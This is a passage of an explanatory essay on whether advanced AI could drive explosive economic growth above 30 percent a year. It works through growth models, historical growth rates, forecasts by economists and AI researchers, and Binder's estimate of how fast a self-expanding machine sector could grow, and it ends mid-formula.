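# Could AI raise economic growth above 30 percent a year, and what would happen to ordinary sectors?

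## What growth of 30 percent a year means

In the debate about artificial intelligence and the economy, explosive growth means real output growing by at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the current world rate of 3 percent. Some economists and AI researchers think this could happen once machines can do nearly all the work that people do. Others expect growth to stay in single digits, because some tasks, materials and wants are hard to scale up quickly. The two groups also disagree about whether growth would reach shops, restaurants, care homes and housing, or be concentrated in automated industries that make more machines.

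### The vocabulary

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year, and real GDP is the same figure adjusted for price changes. If a bakery sells 100 loaves a day at $4 and a year later sells 100 loaves a day at $5, its revenue rises by a quarter but its real output stays the same. Statisticians don't count the flour separately, because the price of the loaf already includes it, but they do count a new oven, because the bakery keeps it. A country can therefore raise its GDP by building ovens, or robots, without baking any more bread. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world.

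According to a post from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, an economy could double its real output by making twice as many things, or by making the same number of things worth twice as much. In practice, growth has mixed the two.

The bakery's oven, van and building are capital, meaning produced things that help to produce other things. The bakers' work is labour. A bakery can use its profits to buy a second oven, and a whole economy can invest in more capital in the same way, but it cannot manufacture more workers. Economists call an input accumulable if investment can increase it. Suppose the bakers rearrange the kitchen and get 10 percent more bread from the same ovens in the same hours. That gain is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour do not account for.

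Models of automation divide work into tasks. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a type of work, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. In its model, firms give each piece of work to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. Full automation means that machines can do every task needed for production at lower cost than people.

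The benefit of automating only some tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Shoppers switch between butter and margarine when one gets more expensive, so σ is high for that pair. It is low for kneading and baking, because more kneading can't replace baking.

Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5 across tasks, though they note that estimates run from below 1 to above it. For two tasks of equal weight, their production formula then reduces to

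Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b),

where Y is total output and a and b are the amounts of each task, all relative to today. Doubling a alone raises output by a third. Multiplying a by a thousand brings output to just under twice its starting level, and no further increase in a can push it past that. If the two tasks were perfect substitutes, the same thousandfold increase would multiply output by about 500. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth comes down to which of these cases is closer to the truth.

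### The arithmetic and the threshold

Small differences in annual rates turn into enormous ones, because each year's growth builds on the last.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 7% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

An economy growing at 2 percent needs more than 130 years to achieve what one growing at 30 percent achieves in ten.

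In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. This figure is easy to mistake for an annual growth rate, but it is the total gain over several years. Annual growth in the same scenario reaches 15 percent, half the rate required for explosive growth.

The 30 percent threshold goes back to a report that Ajeya Cotra drafted for Open Philanthropy in 2020 on when "transformative AI" might arrive. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), Cotra described this as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. The draft needed a more measurable definition. According to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020), it defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used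 it wherever it was profitable. Ten times the current rate is roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson (2021), then asked whether economics gave strong reasons to rule such growth out. It took the top of the range and defined explosive growth as anything above 30 percent. The threshold is a convention, since nothing in growth theory makes 30 percent special and a world growing at 25 percent would be nearly as strange.

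*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightened the definition, counting growth as explosive only when gross world product in some year exceeds 130 percent of its maximum over all previous years. This comparison excludes recoveries from disaster. If a war halved world output and it rebounded by 40 percent the next year, the growth rate would exceed 30 percent, but output would still be only 70 percent of its old peak. The growth must also show up in official statistics that are compiled at least as well as those of today's richest countries and that include new kinds of product.

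### A jump, a fast decade and growth without end

One year above the threshold meets that definition, and is far easier to reach than ten. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that US real GDP per person would rise at least 15 percent above its earlier peak within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that it would not. MacAskill's side would win even if growth fell back to 2 percent the year after. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces the terms, which imply a 20 percent chance of the jump.

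Erdil and Besiroglu give a different mechanism for each kind of fast growth. Automating a large share of work within a few years could cause a burst of growth that subsides once output reaches a higher level. A decade of fast growth requires something that keeps multiplying. The stock of AI workers could do so, even without further technological progress, if each one costs little enough to build compared with what it produces. For growth to keep accelerating, each round of investment has to raise output more than proportionally, which can happen when machines improve technology as well as adding to the workforce.

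Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the number of machines that one machine can build in a year to show the difference between steady and accelerating growth. If that number stays fixed, output grows at a constant rate, possibly a very high one. If it rises, the machines double in number in the first year, triple in the second, and so on. Taken literally, some equations of this kind imply infinite output at a finite date, and Davidson lists this implausible result among the objections to them.

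How strong an objection is depends on which of these claims it addresses. A limit on land or copper that binds at a hundred times today's output is a serious problem for the claim that growth could accelerate forever, but it has little bearing on whether growth could be extraordinary in 2033. Slow adoption by firms would spread the gains over decades and make any burst of growth smaller, but it leaves open how fast a fully automated economy might eventually grow.

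### The historical record

Economists call the countries with the highest incomes and most advanced technology the frontier, and they usually take the United States to represent it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) observes that US growth per person has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and apparently none of them changed the long-run rate. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a commentary on Jones's essay, suggests that it may have taken all of those inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent.

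Over a longer span, steady growth is the exception. According to *Eureka all day long* (The Economist, 2025), world output grew by an average of 0.1 percent a year in the seventeen centuries before 1700, a rate at which it doubles in about 700 years. Growth rose to 0.5 percent between 1700 and 1820, reached 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century and averaged 2.8 percent in the twentieth. The Industrial Revolution thus multiplied the growth rate more than tenfold, but this took most of two centuries and still left growth below 3 percent. Davidson cites a series in which world growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Figures for the distant past are much less reliable than modern ones, and whether the pattern is any guide to future growth is disputed.

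Some countries have grown much faster than those at the technological frontier by adopting machines and methods that already existed elsewhere, which is quicker than inventing them. The *Growth Report* of a commission led by the economist Michael Spence counted 13 economies that had averaged at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or longer since 1950. Bretton Woods Project's *Everything old is new again* (2008) lists them: nine in East and Southeast Asia (Japan, Korea, China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia), along with Botswana, Brazil, Oman and Malta. Double-digit growth is harder to sustain. Werker (2012) looked for economies that averaged 10 percent or more over any eight consecutive years, and found that Singapore, Japan and Hong Kong did so briefly at the start of their rise, Botswana did so for much longer, and South Korea never did. Tamay Besiroglu,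 arguing for explosive growth in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, counts such episodes as precedents for very high growth, but these economies grew by adopting existing technology, and a country already at the frontier cannot grow that way.

Guyana's real GDP grew by more than 30 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024. Growth averaged 47 percent a year, according to the IMF (2025), as oil production rose rapidly. In 2024, oil output grew by nearly 58 percent and the rest of the economy by just over 13 percent. Growth slowed in 2025, to 19.3 percent according to a later IMF figure given in *Guyana set to remain Caribbean’s fastest-growing economy*, from Guyana's Department of Public Information, or 15.4 percent according to the World Bank.

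Guyana is a poor guide to whether the world could grow this fast, because it is a small country selling oil to a very large world market, and the world has no outside customers. But it does show that one booming industry can push a country's GDP growth above 30 percent a year while farms, builders and shops grow less than half as fast.

### Why growth is normally slow

Building more machines makes a country richer, but diminishing returns limit how fast it can grow this way. Davidson asks the reader to imagine adding machines while the number of workers and the technology stay the same. Eventually every worker has as many machines as they can use, and another adds very little.

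A standard formula puts numbers on the point. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3,

where L is labour, K is capital and A is total factor productivity. Doubling capital alone raises output by 23 percent, and it takes ten times the capital to double output. Ten times the machines also wear out ten times as much equipment each year, and the country has to pay for the replacements out of an income that has only doubled. At some point all of its investment goes on replacement, and growth from this source stops. Doubling labour along with capital would double output, but investment cannot produce workers.

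That leaves A, which must supply the growth in income per person in the long run. People raise A by having ideas, and ideas have been getting harder to find. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, while the growth rate of income per person has stayed constant. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from earlier work on the US economy, in which each 1 percent increase in research effort supports about 0.32 percent more productivity. At that rate, research effort must rise almost ninefold for productivity to double without progress slowing. Countries have so far increased research effort by training and employing more researchers. They may not be able to keep doing so as population growth slows, so Davidson considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible.

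Both brakes depend on people being scarce. If machines could do a baker's or a researcher's whole job, investing in more machines would increase the supply of labour, and the formula above would behave very differently.

### Current predictions

People who build AI tend to make the high growth forecasts, though not all of these reach 30 percent. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested about 10 to 15 percent a year. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that 10 to 20 percent was possible but 300 percent was not. He worried that growth might reach 50 percent around Silicon Valley while barely rising elsewhere. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the essay "Situational Awareness" that the coming decade could bring 30 percent "and beyond". Sholto Douglas, an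 Anthropic researcher, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop equates this with growth of 100 percent a year, but three doublings in a decade would require only 23 percent a year.

Most economists forecast far slower growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a range of estimates, and in most of them AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. That would keep growth in rich countries in the low single digits. Two of the estimates are much higher, with Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh getting about 18 percent a year in a scenario of full automation within 20 years, and a model from the research group Epoch AI giving 30 percent by 2035. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect growth that fast so soon.

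*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap largely to the fact that AI researchers expect machines with general human-level ability and few economists do. Cunningham's summaries support this explanation. Daron Acemoglu's figure, the lowest, is based on AI affecting 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, whereas Korinek and Suh's figure of 18 percent is based on machines eventually doing all tasks.

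## The case that replacing workers with machines makes growth explosive

### How diminishing returns disappear

Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job for less than a person costs. A bakery could then buy robot bakers as well as ovens. In the production formula Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, L would include robots as well as people, so investment could increase both L and K. Doubling both doubles output, because 2^0.7 × 2^0.3 = 2. Each further doubling would do the same, so returns to investment would no longer diminish.

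Robots are themselves capital. Once they far outnumber human workers, and as long as investors keep robots and other equipment in whatever proportion pays best, output rises in step with the total capital stock. The rest is bookkeeping. Each year the economy adds its investment to the stock and loses some of the stock to wear, which economists call depreciation. If s is the share of output invested, d is the depreciation rate and K now includes the robots, capital grows by sY − dK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

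growth = s ÷ (K/Y) − d

K/Y is the capital-output ratio, the amount of capital per dollar of yearly output. Suppose a fully automated economy invests 20 percent of its output, has a ratio of 2.5 and loses 5 percent of its capital a year, all ordinary values. Investment adds 20 / 2.5 = 8 percent to its capital each year, so after the 5 percent loss the economy grows at an ordinary 3 percent.

Automation allows higher investment to raise growth permanently. Suppose the country doubles its investment to 40 percent of output, for which the formula gives growth of 11 percent. With human workers, capital grows by 11 percent at first, but output grows more slowly, so the ratio of capital to output rises. By the time the ratio reaches 5, growth has fallen back to the 3 percent that population and technology can support. With robots, the ratio stays at 2.5 and growth stays at 11 percent.

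| Share of output invested | Capital-output ratio | Depreciation per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 5% | 3% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 5% | 15% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 20% | 30% |

Explosive growth therefore needs more than robots that can do every job. Investing half of output at a capital-to-output ratio of 2.5 would get growth to only about half of 30 percent a year. To reach 30 percent, each dollar of capital would also have to produce about 71 cents of output a year instead of 40.

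Investment could rise a lot, since some East Asian economies have saved 40 percent of their income, but it is less clear whether it would. Trammell and Korinek note that automation moves income from people who live on wages to people who live on capital, who currently save more. If retirees own most of the capital, however, saving could fall.

The capital-output ratio would fall if the machines that replace workers were cheap for what they produce, or if they ran day and night. It would also fall if people invested in factories and chips instead of houses, which tie up a lot of capital for each dollar of yearly output. But chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than houses. As the table shows, raising depreciation from 5 to 20 percent cuts growth from 31 percent to 16 percent.

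Automation might spread even if robots never get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek consider a robot that can do any job but costs too much to be worth building. If technology keeps raising wages while the robot's price stays the same, the robot eventually becomes cheaper than a worker. They conclude that rapid growth will probably come eventually if such machines are possible at any price, but the argument doesn't establish when. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a different mechanism that produces even faster growth. As data and capital accumulate, machines become able to do more tasks, and output in the model becomes infinite in finite time, even if machines and people are poor substitutes at any given level of automation.

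Even if machines replaced workers, production would still need land and minerals, which investment cannot increase. Natural resources currently account for less than 5 percent of income. If their share stayed at 5 percent, doubling the number of machines would raise output by 93 percent instead of 100 percent. That shortfall would stop investment in machines from sustaining growth forever by itself, but Trammell and Korinek calculate that each 1 percent of technological progress would then support 20 percent growth in output, compared with about 1.5 percent today.

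### Cheap AI workers, more ideas and a one-time surge

Erdil and Besiroglu in effect estimate how low the capital-output ratio could go when they argue that the AI workforce could expand very fast. They take a published estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and price that much computing at 2023 rates, which comes to about $15,000 per AI worker. They find that if each AI worker does the work of an average American, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output grows by 30 percent a year. In the growth formula, that corresponds to a ratio of about two-thirds.

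The result depends heavily on three of its inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu treat depreciation as negligible in the main calculation, although their own price for computing assumes that a chip lasts three years. With depreciation of 30 percent, they say, the investment share has to double to 40 percent, which seems the fairer figure. They also mention an estimate of the computing needed to match a brain that is ten times higher, which would raise the cost of an AI worker to $150,000. Even investing all of output would then barely be enough.

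The third input is a robot body, for jobs that need one. The $15,000 covers only computing, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot at about $100,000. If every AI worker needed a robot, meeting their condition would require investing about 83 percent of output, before any depreciation. This overstates the problem, because many jobs need no body and a robot can work three shifts. Computing is also getting cheaper. At the rate they cite, its cost halves every two and a half years, which would cut the price of an AI worker's computing by a factor of 16 in ten years. Because of the need for robots, the argument is strongest for office work and weakest for construction and care.

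The argument so far holds technology fixed. Letting it improve adds the second driver, increasing returns. An oven can serve only one bakery, but a recipe can serve all of them at once, so doubling every machine doubles output even without new ideas. Doubling research effort as well brings new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that twice the research eventually supports about 25 percent more productivity, which raises output to two and a half times its old level. The capital-output ratio then falls from 2.5 to 2, so growth at the same 20 percent investment share rises from 3 percent to 5, and another doubling raises it further.

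Growth accelerates if the exponent on the inputs that investment can increase, plus 0.32 for the response of ideas to research, exceeds 1. Today capital is the only such input, so the sum is 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62. Full automation raises the exponent to 1 and the sum to 1.32. Any exponent above 0.68 is enough, so growth can still accelerate even if land or other fixed inputs hold it back a fair amount. Davidson doesn't regard the growing difficulty of finding ideas as a decisive objection, because the models already include that difficulty and a research workforce that grows with output can more than offset it.

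The third driver is the rapid automation of many tasks, which can produce a burst of growth even if machines can't do the rest. With σ at 0.5, making half of all tasks practically free doubles output, as in the earlier two-task example. Output doubles again when the displaced workers move to the other half. If machines take over 90 percent of tasks, each of these two steps multiplies output by ten, so output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average 58 percent a year if this took ten years and 17 percent if it took thirty. It would average more than 30 percent only if the whole change took less than about seventeen years.

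Erdil and Besiroglu call this the weakest of their three arguments. It assumes a practically unlimited supply of machine labour, but they estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. They also know of no reason why the tasks left to people should make up 10 percent of the total rather than 25. Taking all their arguments and objections together, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

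### The GATE simulation

Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, built a computer model in which some of these mechanisms interact. *GATE* (2025) describes its three linked parts. In the first, investment buys computer chips and pays for research that makes chips and software more efficient. In the second, larger training runs let AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the chips not used for training run "digital workers" that perform them. In the third, people and digital workers use ordinary capital to produce output, some of which goes back into chips and research. The default σ between tasks is about 0.6, so tasks that only people can do limit output.

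*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports simulations with default settings in which world growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. For growth to pass 30 percent, AI must be able to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had both expected bottlenecks to restrain growth more.

They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less in it, investors think there is an even chance that automation will stall at 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

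The default run also predicted 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Growth rises so early partly because a single imaginary planner makes every investment decision, knows how automation will unfold, and cares only about people's consumption over time. The planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, fifty times the $500 billion commitment for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the gap. Adding cautious investors and imperfect rewards for research lowers the initial investment from 24 percent of world output to 15 percent, still far above actual investment.

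A second assumption matters as much. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the model, acknowledges that the model assumes software can replace people in every task without robots. The model also leaves out any improvement in technology outside AI, which lowers its growth estimates. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

GATE's dates deserve little weight because they follow from an investment boom many times larger than the real one. The link between the share of tasks that AI can do and the rate of growth is more useful, because it held even with the three brakes in place. But it still depends on the assumption that digital workers can lay bricks and cook meals without any equipment of their own.

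Epoch AI also published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who praised the model but doubted that one fixed number could describe how people and AI work together. An AI that assists experienced staff this year might replace or supervise them a few years later. He also objected to the idea of accumulating labour, arguing that the economy accumulates chips and software, and people switch on digital workers when they need them.

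### The argument from history

World growth has sped up enormously over ten thousand years, and Davidson argues that the mechanism behind this could restart. For most of history, better farming produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Population could grow with output, as the stock of machines can now. This loop broke in the richest countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children even though incomes were rising. Growth there stopped accelerating soon afterwards. AI that can replace workers would restore the loop, because output would pay for more AI systems instead of more children.

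Davidson cites work by the economist Michael Kremer that supports the first part of this story. Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Their ranking by technology in 1500 CE matched their ranking by initial population, as one would expect if more people produce more ideas. Five regions is a very small sample, though, and Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate.

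Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model of this loop to the whole historical record. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. The model also predicts much faster growth after 1960 than actually occurred. Davidson argues that this is because the model assumes population still rises with output, and that its predictions therefore hold only if AI takes over the role population used to play. This defence is reasonable, but it means the historical curve cannot show whether or when explosive growth will begin, because that depends on someone first building the AI.

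The curve may be misleading. Many economic historians see one large jump around the Industrial Revolution and no steady acceleration before it, and growth rose faster in that period than Roodman's model predicts. Korinek also favours a break of this kind in *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review that Davidson commissioned. Korinek compares extrapolating economic growth to extrapolating the size of living things, which stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew to the size of dinosaurs. Continuing that curve would have predicted animals tall enough to touch the moon by now.

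Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. This combines a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives by then with a chance of more than a third that, if it does, it causes explosive growth.

### Benjamin Jones's objections

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who wrote *A.I. and Our Economic Future*) also reviewed the report, and thought 30 percent growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, it might do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends almost entirely on the figure for ancient growth. If growth started at 0.03 percent, it rose a hundredfold, and if it started at zero, the ratio is infinite. The historical increase was about 3 percentage points, far less than 30.

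Davidson accepted part of this objection. But an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3 percent, and would have been wrong. The comparison seems to be a good reason not to rule out 30 percent in advance, but weak evidence that it will happen.

Jones also asked what such growth would involve. After 25 years of 30 percent growth, people would be roughly a thousand times richer. Americans today have only about a hundred times the income a person needs to avoid starving. New industries would have to replace old ones faster than they ever have, despite opposition from pilots, doctors and airlines with something to lose. In many cases, more machines wouldn't help. A city can add any number of self-driving cars without getting anyone across town sooner, and may make traffic worse. Raising transport's output a thousandfold would require a much faster way to travel.

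Davidson replied that a large part of the increase requires no inventions. Some people already consume $1 million of goods and services a year, while average world output per person is around $10,000. Raising the average to $1 million would multiply output by a hundred, which takes about 18 years at 30 percent growth. Jones answered that this is catch-up growth, and that poor countries mostly stay poor because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights. Davidson thought a shortage of skilled people was also part of the explanation, and that AI could supply the skills.

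They also differed over bottlenecks. Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by 50 percent, while Davidson got a fourfold increase. The difference comes largely from σ, which Davidson set at two-thirds. The same formula gives Jones's figure when σ is about 0.37. By the end, Jones objected only to the idea that such growth could continue for a very long time. A century at 30 percent would multiply income 250 billion times, but he found a decade of it more plausible.

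Korinek raised a different possibility, in which AI takes off but human GDP grows only modestly. In this scenario, people on one island sell oil to AIs on another, whose economy doubles every year, and buy marvellous services in return. But those services are only a small part of what people consume, and the AIs' demand for energy pushes up everyone's fuel bills. Korinek described this as one of the scenarios he considered most central.

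### The 2023 debate

In a June 2023 exchange in Asterisk, Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy estimated the chance of explosive growth, assuming AI could do most or all human work. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or longer. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent, with most of Clancy's probability on growth near the bottom of the explosive range.

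Clancy started from the fact that growth has stayed steady through a long history of automation. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the remaining tasks. If ideas also get 1 percent harder to find each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2 percent. Growth would speed up only if automation became much faster or machines could do everything. Clancy expected many small obstacles to prevent both, even if no single one was decisive. They include licences, missing data, crops that take a season to grow and audiences that prefer live musicians.

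Besiroglu answered that each earlier machine took over a narrow range of tasks and forced firms to reorganise around it, whereas one general AI system could take over many tasks at once. Besiroglu expected computing power to grow fast enough for automation to spread from the first 20 percent of tasks to 90 percent in only a few decades. Even if people still did a quarter of tasks, output could then rise tenfold or a hundredfold.

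Neither Clancy nor Besiroglu disputed that the models point to faster growth, but they disagreed about how far to trust models built to explain 2 percent growth when asking whether growth could reach 20 percent or more. Clancy was willing to predict only some acceleration. Besiroglu started with a probability of 65 percent but ended by suggesting that anything between 25 and 75 percent was a reasonable reading of the evidence.

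## The case for a machine sector that expands by building more of itself

Some of the obstacles Clancy raised, such as audiences' preference for live musicians, affect what consumers buy but not what steelworks and machine-tool factories buy. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, therefore argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that very fast growth needs only a machine sector, a group of automated industries that produce mainly machines, energy and materials for their own expansion. Such growth doesn't depend on robots in shops or hospitals. Binder assumes that AI can do any human job at a competitive cost and asks how fast the machines could then multiply.

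### An economy without people

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, had already asked whether an economy could consist of machines alone. His model treats people and machines as two populations of the same kind. Each absorbs part of the economy's output to maintain itself and multiply, and each supplies work in return. Output Y depends on both kinds of work and on T, a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy:

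Y = F(human work, machine work, T)

Y = what people absorb + what machines absorb

When machines are unproductive, a larger machine population leaves less for people. Above a certain level of productivity, machines produce more than they use, and people gain from having them. Even with no people, the equations allow sufficiently productive machines to replace themselves and multiply until they run short of T. In a related talk, *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), Korinek rejected the idea that such an economy would fail for lack of human customers.

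He also thought the process might have begun. In an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, he describes firms such as Google and Facebook as early artificial agents, and estimates that their part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human part almost stagnated. This is weak evidence for a separate machine economy, since both companies employ people and earn money from human users. The model shows only that a machine economy is possible, and includes no estimate of how fast it would grow.

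### The von Neumann growth rate

*A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), first presented in 1932, gives a way to calculate how fast such a sector could grow. Von Neumann imagined an economy in which industries make goods from one another's products. Doubling every input doubles output, labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and the economy reinvests everything beyond the workers' necessities. He proved that such an economy has a single growth rate, set by the available production methods, and that the interest rate equals it. The assumption of unlimited labour was unrealistic then, but robots that can do any job would make it reasonable.

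Suppose a country has two industries and 100 identical machines that can work in either. A machine in a steel mill makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine factory uses 10 tonnes of steel to build one new machine a year. Ten of the 100 machines wear out each year.

| Machines in mills | Machines in factories | Steel made (tonnes) | New machines | Growth after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
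| 90 | 10 | 900 | 10 | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 50 | 40% |
| 30 | 70 | 300 | 30 | 20% |

With 90 machines in the mills, most of the steel goes to waste, and with 70 in the factories, 40 of them stand idle for lack of steel. An even split gives the fastest growth, 40 percent. This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the maximum rate at which it can expand if it reinvests everything it produces.

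Restaurants use machines but sell nothing to the mills or factories, so adding them to the economy leaves the maximum growth rate at 40 percent, however many tables each waiter serves. Restaurants slow growth only by taking machines that could have made more machines. If they took 20 of the 50 new machines each year, growth would fall to 20 percent. Binder uses the same reasoning to argue that how fast the machine sector grows does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

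The fastest-growing mix is useful even to someone who doesn't want steel or machines. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes turnpike theorems, which show that the best route to a distant goal stays close to the path of fastest expansion for most of the way. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in 20 years should spend most of those years building mills and machine factories, and switch to making shoes near the end.

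### Binder's calculation

Real economies have hundreds of industries, and government statisticians record what each one buys from the others in input-output tables. The entry for aluminium smelting lists the electricity, ore and machining it uses, and the entry for aircraft lists the aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points.

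*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's technical study, uses the US tables for 2017. It covers 398 industries and adds two more, for robots and data centres. Other official figures show how much equipment and building each industry needs per dollar of output, and how fast these wear out. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4 percent. Roads, water systems and public power stations raise the total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion. A computer then looks for the mix of industries in which every product satisfies

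output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital required

with the same growth rate throughout. Only one mix works, and its growth rate is the von Neumann rate. In the two-industry example, the 50 new machines consist of 10 replacements and 40 percent of 100.

Machines that replace workers cost little. Binder prices a mass-produced robot body at $30,000. If it works around the clock at jobs that would otherwise cost $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. He estimates that one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers, or roughly $3,300 per worker. This is far below Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000, mostly because Binder assumes a server works all year, while a person works about 2,000 hours.

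The result depends more on how intensively factories use their equipment. The table converts Binder's continuous growth rates into growth over 12 months.

| Use of equipment | Growth if labour is free | With robot and computing costs | With those costs ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 84% | 75% | 39% |
| Full output within today's shifts | 116% | 105% | 52% |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 134% | 120% | 58% |
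| Every hour of the year | 297% | 253% | 99% |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two rows. With robot and computing costs included, the growth rates in those rows drop to about 80 and 160 percent after allowing for building delays and costlier minerals and energy. Output would then double in 14 or nine months, which is the basis for the headline claim that it could double roughly every year. Coarser data for 16 rich countries give an average doubling time of 1.3 years if labour is free, with Germany the slowest at 1.8 years.

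These figures are far above the 3 percent that the growth formula in the previous section gave for an automated economy with ordinary investment, mainly because the machine sector reinvests everything. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining fifth replaces capital that has worn out. The machine sector also puts no capital into houses, shops or hospitals. None of this growth requires inventions beyond the AI and robots.

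### What the machine sector would make

Construction, machinery, vehicles, electronics, primary metals and fabricated metals together make up about 10 percent of US output today. In the mix of output that grows fastest, they make up 62 percent, and machinery alone rises from 1 percent to 17 percent. Robots account for 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5 percent. Binder pictures robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes doing the work, and little that looks like a consumer economy.

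His estimate is for physical output. He doesn't convert it to GDP because goods made entirely by machines would become so cheap that today's prices would be a poor guide to their value. On the fastest growth path, he doesn't need prices because steel, electricity and machine tools all double in the same time. On other paths they grow at different rates, so measuring the economy's overall growth requires deciding how much each product counts.

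People would presumably want to consume some of the output. Binder calculates that if the economy reinvested half of it, output would double every 20 months, or grow 52 percent a year, and the goods and services going to people would grow just as fast. The same robots and materials could build homes as well as factories.

He also expects growth to speed up once engineers redesign production for machines. Robots need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable, which would allow faster expansion. An economy that doubles every year grows a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine is a negligible part of the economy for almost all of that time. Some old methods would help too. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne, and workers would be cheap in this economy. With such changes, his central estimate is a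 doubling every four to eight months. That figure is more speculative, since it depends on how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment.

### Starting from today's economy

The United States couldn't start at these speeds, because it has few autonomous robots and only a small industry making the tools to build them. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double once AI can do all human work.

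His simplest model of this period splits the economy in two. Each year investors divert a fixed share of GDP into an autonomous sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital K therefore increases each year by

(growth rate × K) + (diverted share × GDP)

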